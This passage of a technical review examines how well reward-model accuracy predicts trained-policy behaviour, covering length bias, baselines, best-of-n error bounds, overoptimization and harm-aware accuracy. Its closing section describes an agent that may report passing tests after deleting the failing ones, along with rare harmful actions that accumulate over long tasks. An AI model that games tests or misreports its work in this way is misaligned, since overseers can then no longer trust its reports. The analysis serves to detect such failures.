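The strength of the link between length and preference varies between datasets. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length had the strongest association with people's choices of any feature studied. But predictions based on length and other text features were right for only 54.8% of 17,908 pairs from later in the conversations. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a modest effect of length in a set of human preferences. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model choosing among five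 responses picked the longest one for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% by chance.

Correcting for length alone can replace one bias with its opposite. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gave less weight to training pairs with a longer chosen response and more to pairs with a longer rejected one, then retrained a reward model. It tested the model on RM-Bench, where the correct response has the more elaborate style in "easy" pairs and the plainer style in "hard" ones. Accuracy rose by 30 points to 72.0% on hard pairs but fell by 41 points to 46.3% on easy pairs. The researchers included this crude correction as a baseline for their own method, not as a carefully tuned remedy.

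Lamparth and colleagues warn that correcting one bias can shift optimization pressure onto others. They developed this argument for explicit rewards and say that extending it to implicit rewards needs further support, because an implicit reward exists only after the policy has been trained.

### What an accuracy figure should beat

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, but a simple rule may do better. Singhal and colleagues measured the accuracy of always picking the longer response. If this rule gets 62% on a test set, a model that gets 70% improves on guessing by 20 points but on the rule by 8.

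Subtracting the baseline doesn't show whether the model uses the same shortcut. For that, developers can report accuracy separately for pairs in which the chosen response is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. Here are two models with the same overall accuracy on 1,000 pairs:

| | Chosen response longer (620 pairs) | Chosen response shorter (380 pairs) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 527 correct (85%) | 173 correct (46%) | 70% |
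| Model B | 446 correct (72%) | 254 correct (67%) | 70% |

On a new dataset where the chosen response is longer in only 30% of pairs, Model A would fall to about 57% if its accuracy on each type of pair stayed the same. Model B would score 68%.

An existing reward model can provide a more demanding baseline. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, scored five open DPO datasets with FsfairX, an explicit reward model. On four of them, including UltraFeedback, it gave the chosen response the higher reward in only 70% to 80% of pairs. A DPO policy with 75% accuracy on one of these datasets may therefore predict its labels no better than a model that anyone can download. (FsfairX's own training data may overlap with these datasets, which would make its score too high.)

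The reference model's ranking accuracy is another useful baseline, because it shows how many pairs a language model gets right before preference training. This accuracy can be high. Before DPO, for example, Zephyr ranked 78.9% of the pairs in a synthetic dataset correctly. The implicit reward doesn't automatically retain this accuracy, so it can score below the baseline.

In RMGAP, such a baseline built on Qwen beat the Tülu DPO model's implicit reward by 6 points. Zhou and Li used Qwen's own log-probabilities without further preference training. They gave each token 7% less weight than the one before, so about 89% of the weight fell on the first 30 tokens. Because Qwen and Tülu are different language models, a fairer test would score the Tülu reference model in the same way.

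When the reference model is unavailable, *Reward Auditor* uses scores computed from the policy's probabilities alone. The baseline is essential for such scores because without it, nobody can tell how much of the accuracy came from preference training.

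## Does accuracy predict how the trained model behaves?

In recent tests, accuracy predicted the trained model's behavior only weakly. One question is whether a DPO policy with accurate implicit rewards also writes better responses. Another is whether a more accurate standalone reward model leads to a better policy. These questions need separate evidence because a DPO policy both scores and writes responses, while a reward model only scores what another model writes.

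### Accuracy and win rate during DPO

Chen and colleagues followed Pythia-2.8B through one epoch of DPO on Anthropic's data. At successive checkpoints, they measured the model's ranking accuracy and calculated its win rate by having GPT-4 judge 500 of the model's responses to training prompts. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. Once the weights had moved far enough from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

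The loss on held-out pairs was still falling as the policy's responses got worse, so this wasn't ordinary overfitting. The falling loss means the implicit reward was getting better at predicting new labels, but it doesn't show that its accuracy rose, because loss can fall without any change in accuracy. The experiment also compared win rate with ranking accuracy, not with implicit reward accuracy.

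In a second experiment, they varied how much the reference model counts. They replaced the margin in the DPO loss with

$$\beta\,(\delta_{\text{policy}} - \gamma\,\delta_{\text{ref}})$$

where each $\delta$ is, as before, a model's log-ratio between the chosen and rejected responses. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, and $\gamma = 0$ removes the reference model from the loss. Over nine values from 0 to 2, ranking accuracy and win rate moved together more closely when $\gamma$ was large. Chen and colleagues suspect that a policy that goes too far in widening margins loses some of the writing ability it gained in pretraining.

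The experiments used one small model, one dataset and one judge, and each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points. Two later results described above directly concern implicit reward accuracy. Chittepu and colleagues' most accurate policy, at 80%, had lower win rates than one at 71%. A policy with 99.3% accuracy on Hamiltonian cycles couldn't produce any.

### Two reward models with the same accuracy

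When a reward model guides another model, where its errors fall matters as much as how many it makes. Suppose a policy can write 16 responses to a prompt, all equally likely, with true quality from 1 (worst) to 16 (best). Reward model P ranks them correctly except that it reverses the order of the six worst. Reward model Q puts the worst response first and ranks the rest correctly. Each model gets 15 of the 120 pairs wrong, so both are 87.5% accurate.

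The table shows the average true quality of the response that best-of-n sampling returns with each model:

| Samples | Reward model P | Reward model Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| 16 | 15.5 | 6.2 |
| 64 | 16.0 | 1.2 |

P's errors affect the result only if every sample in the batch is among the six worst responses. Q's error affects it whenever the batch includes the worst response, which happens in 64% of batches of 16 and 98% of batches of 64.

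If a benchmark's test pairs left out the worst response, Q would score 100% and P about 90%. Developers usually choose test pairs before they know what the policy will write, so they can easily miss an error that later training exploits.

### What a low error rate guarantees

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, work out how much harm such errors can do. They define the pairwise error $\varepsilon$ as the share of pairs that the reward model orders differently from the true reward, when both responses come from the reference model. (A tie under only one of the two rewards counts as half an error.)

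Best-of-n sampling can make a response at most $n$ times as likely as under the reference model. The reward model's predicted win rate over the reference model can therefore exceed the true win rate by at most $n\varepsilon$. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 11.7%, slightly below 12.5% because two samples can be the same response. With four samples, the limit is 47 points, and the actual gap is 17 points, since reward model Q predicts a win rate of 80% and the true rate is 63%. With nine or more samples, the limit is above 100 points, so it no longer rules out any gap.

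Their main theorem compares best-of-n with any other policy $\pi^*$. Up to a constant factor, best-of-n's win rate falls short of that policy's by at most

$$n\,\varepsilon\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad M = \frac{n}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$$

The term $\mathcal{E}_M$ is the part of $\pi^*$'s probability that exceeds $M$ times the reference model's. As $n$ grows, the first term grows, but $\mathcal{E}_M$ shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to include responses that the reference model seldom writes. Sriraman and Block prove that with a well-chosen $n$, no other way of selecting from scored samples has a much better worst case than best-of-n sampling. Low pairwise error is therefore useful for best-of-n sampling, as long as $n$ suits the error rate.

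They also propose choosing at random from the top-scoring $1/M$ of the samples. With many samples and $M = 4$, Q's top quarter contains the worst response and the three best, so its average quality is 11.5 and doesn't fall as the number of samples grows. But P's average drops from 16 to 14.5.

Low pairwise error doesn't limit squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and true rewards. Multiplying a perfect reward by 100 keeps every ranking right but makes the squared error much larger. Low pairwise error also doesn't limit how much true reward is lost by choosing the responses that score highest. Suppose a reward model gives the same top score to 10% of responses, but 1% of these have a true reward of 0 and the rest have a true reward of $c$. The pairwise error is only about 0.1%. Choosing at random among the top-scoring responses loses 1% of $c$ on average, and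 $c$ can be arbitrarily large.

Sriraman and Block's proof relies on true rewards not being confined to a fixed range. If they had to be between 0 and 1, the loss in this example would be at most 0.01. The result is a warning for cases where a rare failure is extremely harmful, since accuracy gives that failure the same weight as any other mistake.

### Reward overoptimization

The rise and fall in Q's column is an example of reward overoptimization, in which optimizing an imperfect reward eventually lowers the true one. According to *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in 2023 using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. As the policy moved away from the reference model, the gold reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. Rafailov and others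 found a similar curve for methods such as DPO in a 2024 paper.

For best-of-n sampling, the conventional measure of the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.6 nats for 4 samples, 1.8 for 16 and 8.0 for 8,192. Accuracy on the reference model's responses measures the reward model at zero divergence, before any optimization.

Aouad and colleagues asked how far optimization can usefully go with a given amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, no policy can gain more than

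$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula resembles the expected maximum of many normal draws, which grows very slowly with their number. With $p = 1$ and no limit on $K$, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the highest possible gain by only 37%.

To test this, they trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as explicit reward models, using labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They then ran best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 responses on each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward and one based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. Growth in proportion to $M$ fit much worse, explaining 57.1%. The peak still grew slowly when random noise changed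 a third of the labels.

### Why the spread of rewards matters

A policy can learn slowly from a reward model that ranks every response correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that reinforcement learning slows down when the rewards for the policy's own responses have low variance.

A simplified model of training shows why. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, use it to study reward errors. A softmax function turns a number $z(y)$ for each response into a probability. If the responses' features are unrelated, training changes $z(y)$ at the rate

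$$\frac{dz(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where $V$ is the policy's current average reward. Suppose two responses are equally likely. With rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, the rates are 0.2 and −0.2. With rewards of 0.51 and 0.49, they are 0.005 and −0.005, so learning starts 40 times more slowly even though the ranking is the same.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards removes this difference in scale but can magnify meaningless differences, as with tied responses. The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may easily separate a strong model's answers from a weak model's in a benchmark, yet give almost the same score to everything a particular policy writes.

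### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues use the same equation to sort reward errors by their effect on the true reward:

| Error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad response gets a higher reward than the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn to write it |
| A bad but likely response gets a middling reward | Harmful: the policy may get stuck on it |
| A response gets a wrong reward below the policy's starting average | Benign: its probability falls anyway |
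| A very unlikely response gets a wrong reward | Benign: it hardly affects training |
| A mediocre but likely response gets too low a reward | Beneficial: the policy reaches better responses sooner |

The third row has an exception. If the response is the best one available, a below-average reward is harmful because the policy learns to avoid that response. The fourth row holds only for a limited time. For it to hold through longer training, the response must have been less likely at the start, and in the proof the maximum initial probability shrinks exponentially with training time.

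Beneficial errors are the least intuitive. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 29%, and the rest are bad responses with a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.458. Under the true reward, $z$ grows at 0.01 × 1.458, or 0.015, for the best response and at 0.29 × 1.258, or 0.365, for the mediocre one. The mediocre response therefore gains 25 times faster, and the best one loses probability. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, its $z$ falls and only the best response gains.

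Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre response can delay training for an arbitrarily long time if the best response starts out rare enough, but the guaranteed delay is more modest relative to the total training time. If the best response has an initial probability of $q$, training takes time of at least order $q^{-14/13}$ on the true reward and at most order $q^{-1}$ on the wrong reward. Ignoring constants, the guaranteed slowdown is a factor of about 3 when $q$ is one in a million. The proof assumes a single prompt and unrelated responses. When the mediocre and best responses are similar, learning one can help the model learn the other.

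An experiment with Qwen3-1.7B suggests that the effect occurs in language models. Each prompt came with two constraints, such as starting with a verb. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding the model only when it met both could teach it both. But in some cases partial rewards worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed, so the starting probabilities alone don't determine which reward works better.

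### Harm-aware accuracy

If some errors are harmless, counting them all equally makes accuracy a poor guide. Shang and colleagues therefore propose harm-aware accuracy. For preference pairs it is

$$\mathrm{HAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\Big[r(x_i,y_{l,i}) < \max\big\{r(x_i,y_{w,i}),\ \bar V(x_i)\big\}\Big]$$

where $\bar V(x_i)$ is the average reward of responses that the policy writes to the prompt before training. A pair counts as correct if the rejected response scores below either the chosen response or this average.

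Suppose the average is 2, the chosen response scores 0.5 and the rejected one scores 1. This is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because training will make both responses less likely. If the rejected response scored 3, it would be an error under both measures.

Harm-aware accuracy is never lower than ordinary accuracy, and it can be misleadingly high. If the policy already writes better responses than those in the dataset, a reward model could score every rejected response below the average and get 100% while ranking every pair wrongly. The measure also has to be recalculated for each policy.

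To compare the two measures, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, using prompts from UltraFeedback. They trained each model three times with each of 13 reward models, chosen to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. They simulated the true reward with another reward model, ArmoRM, which supplied the labels for measuring accuracy and scored the trained policies.

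Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated better with the increase in true reward than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also tended to produce an increase closer to the best achievable than choosing by ordinary accuracy did. But no version of accuracy had a rank correlation above 0.4 with the increase, and some correlations were negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses didn't consistently help.

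Two unrelated rankings of 13 reward models would have a correlation above 0.4 or below -0.4 about one time in six, so differences between measures for a single language model could be due to chance. The pattern across four language models is stronger evidence, though all four used the same reward models.

Using ArmoRM to simulate the true reward is another limitation, because a reward model may agree with ArmoRM when the two share biases. Shang and colleagues found similar trends with a different simulated reward and with a GPT model as the judge. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive than accuracy on pairs from the training prompts, so part of the problem is the choice of test pairs.

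### When accuracy missed a collapse

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared generative reward models, which write a rationale before choosing between two responses and have no implicit or explicit reward. Two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had nearly equal accuracy on three benchmarks: 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on the human preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). An 8-billion-parameter policy improved after reinforcement learning with Qwen3-14B as the reward model, but the same policy got much worse when trained with RRM-32B, even as its rewards kept rising.

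The models' rationales differed more than their choices. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had an unsound rationale, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. With an unsound rationale, a reward model might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply to a cold one, but only because the sympathetic reply has bullet points. A policy trained on that judgement could learn to add bullet points rather than to be sympathetic.

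Lai and colleagues therefore define a fidelity score, the share of pairs on which both the choice and the rationale are right. Across seven reward models, it had a much higher correlation with the trained policies' average benchmark score than accuracy did. The table also shows the correlations without RRM-32B, calculated from the published scores of the other six:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, all seven | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
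|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Most of accuracy's disadvantage comes from one reward model, RRM-32B. Accuracy was a fairly good predictor among the other six, although correlations from six points are very uncertain. But RRM-32B is the case a developer would most want to detect in advance, and its accuracy did not indicate a problem.

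The fidelity score is an imperfect check because it partly measures agreement with Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference rationales and judged whether each reward model's rationale matched them. Two of the seven reward models had also trained on a similar score. An implicit reward comes without a rationale, so developers can't apply this check to a DPO policy.

### Do better benchmarks predict better?

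Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built *Personalized RewardBench* to measure how well reward models predict the preferences of individual users. They generated pairs in which both responses are of good general quality but only the chosen one meets the user's particular requirements. They ranked six explicit reward models by accuracy on these pairs, and then by the responses a 0.5-billion-parameter policy produced when each model was used for best-of-16 sampling and for reinforcement learning.

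On Ma and colleagues' benchmark, the rank correlation between accuracy and response quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 on two older personalized test sets. With six reward models, a random ranking would do at least as well as the benchmark about a third of the time for best-of-16 and a quarter of the time for reinforcement learning, although Ma and colleagues describe the benchmark's correlation as strong.

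The paper supports its claim with narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy. These intervals show that around a thousand pairs per domain are enough to measure accuracy well, but they don't reduce the uncertainty from comparing only six reward models. Another measure in the paper, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, was 0.92 and 0.93, but it was 0.66 to 0.70 even for the older test sets, whose rank correlations were close to zero.

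The three studies give similar figures for ordinary accuracy, despite their different conclusions:

| Study | Reward models | Policies | Optimization | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Four, 1–3 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4, some negative |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | One, 8 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 |
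| Ma and colleagues | 6 | One, 0.5 billion parameters | Best-of-16 and reinforcement learning | 0.26 and 0.37 |

These correlations don't all measure the same thing, since Lai and colleagues report ordinary correlations and the other two studies report rank correlations. Lai and colleagues' seven reward models were also all between 72.9% and 76.3% accurate on HelpSteer3, and this narrow range makes any relationship harder to detect. Shang and colleagues covered a wider range, so a narrow range can't explain their low correlations.

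How well accuracy predicts behavior also depends on the optimization method. Lai and colleagues note that RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with best-of-n results in Malik and colleagues' tests but often failed to predict RLHF results. A plausible reason is that best-of-n sampling depends only on how rewards rank the responses the policy already writes. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further, and its progress also depends on the spread of rewards and on which responses are likely at the start.

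The PPE benchmark was also tested by comparing reward model scores with the performance of policies trained with DPO. Lai and colleagues point out that this setup uses a fixed set of training responses. A reward model only has to label those responses well, whereas in reinforcement learning it keeps scoring new ones. A benchmark that predicts DPO results may therefore miss errors that appear later in reinforcement learning.

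Matching the test pairs to their intended use should make accuracy more predictive. Ma and colleagues judged the final responses by the same personal requirements that determined the labels, and their benchmark predicted the results better than the two that didn't match. Shang and colleagues likewise got better predictions from training prompts than from a general benchmark. In both cases, a good match still left most of the variation in the results unexplained.

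### Behaviour outside the comparisons

Preference training can also change abilities that the comparisons never test. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on Chatbot Arena prompts, using several reward models. One reward model, trained on correct labels alone, raised the policy's score on the chat benchmark WildBench from 72.8 to 84.3 but lowered its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 67.6 to 58.3. With the original Qwen3-8B as the reward model, the AIME score fell only to 64.8, even though that reward model was less accurate on RewardBench 2 (82.7% compared with 89.2%).

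Long autonomous tasks differ even more from a typical preference pair. An agent working on a large program may take hundreds of actions before it reports back. If it reports that all the tests now pass, an annotator who sees only the report can't tell whether the agent fixed the program or deleted the failing tests. Labels based on such reports contain no information about the difference, so a model with perfect accuracy on them could still do either.

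Small risks also add up over a long task. If an agent has a 1% chance of taking a harmful action at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in 100 steps is 63%. A comparison of single replies could easily miss behavior that occurs only 1% of the time.

Aouad and colleagues expect long-running agents to make overoptimization worse. They cite *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a theoretical study of an agent that optimizes an imperfect objective over a very large number of possible outcomes. In that model, the result is catastrophic with high probability. The study doesn't measure how often real agents fail.

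Shang and colleagues' categories don't yet cover such tasks either, because in their theory each complete response gets one reward. The researchers suggest that studying multi-turn conversations, or rewards for individual steps, may reveal other ways that errors affect training. An agent's early actions can determine which situations it meets later, so a reward error that is harmless in a single reply might lead the agent to a part of the task where the reward model is much less accurate. Developers can find such failures only by letting the agent carry out whole tasks and examining its actions as well as its final report.
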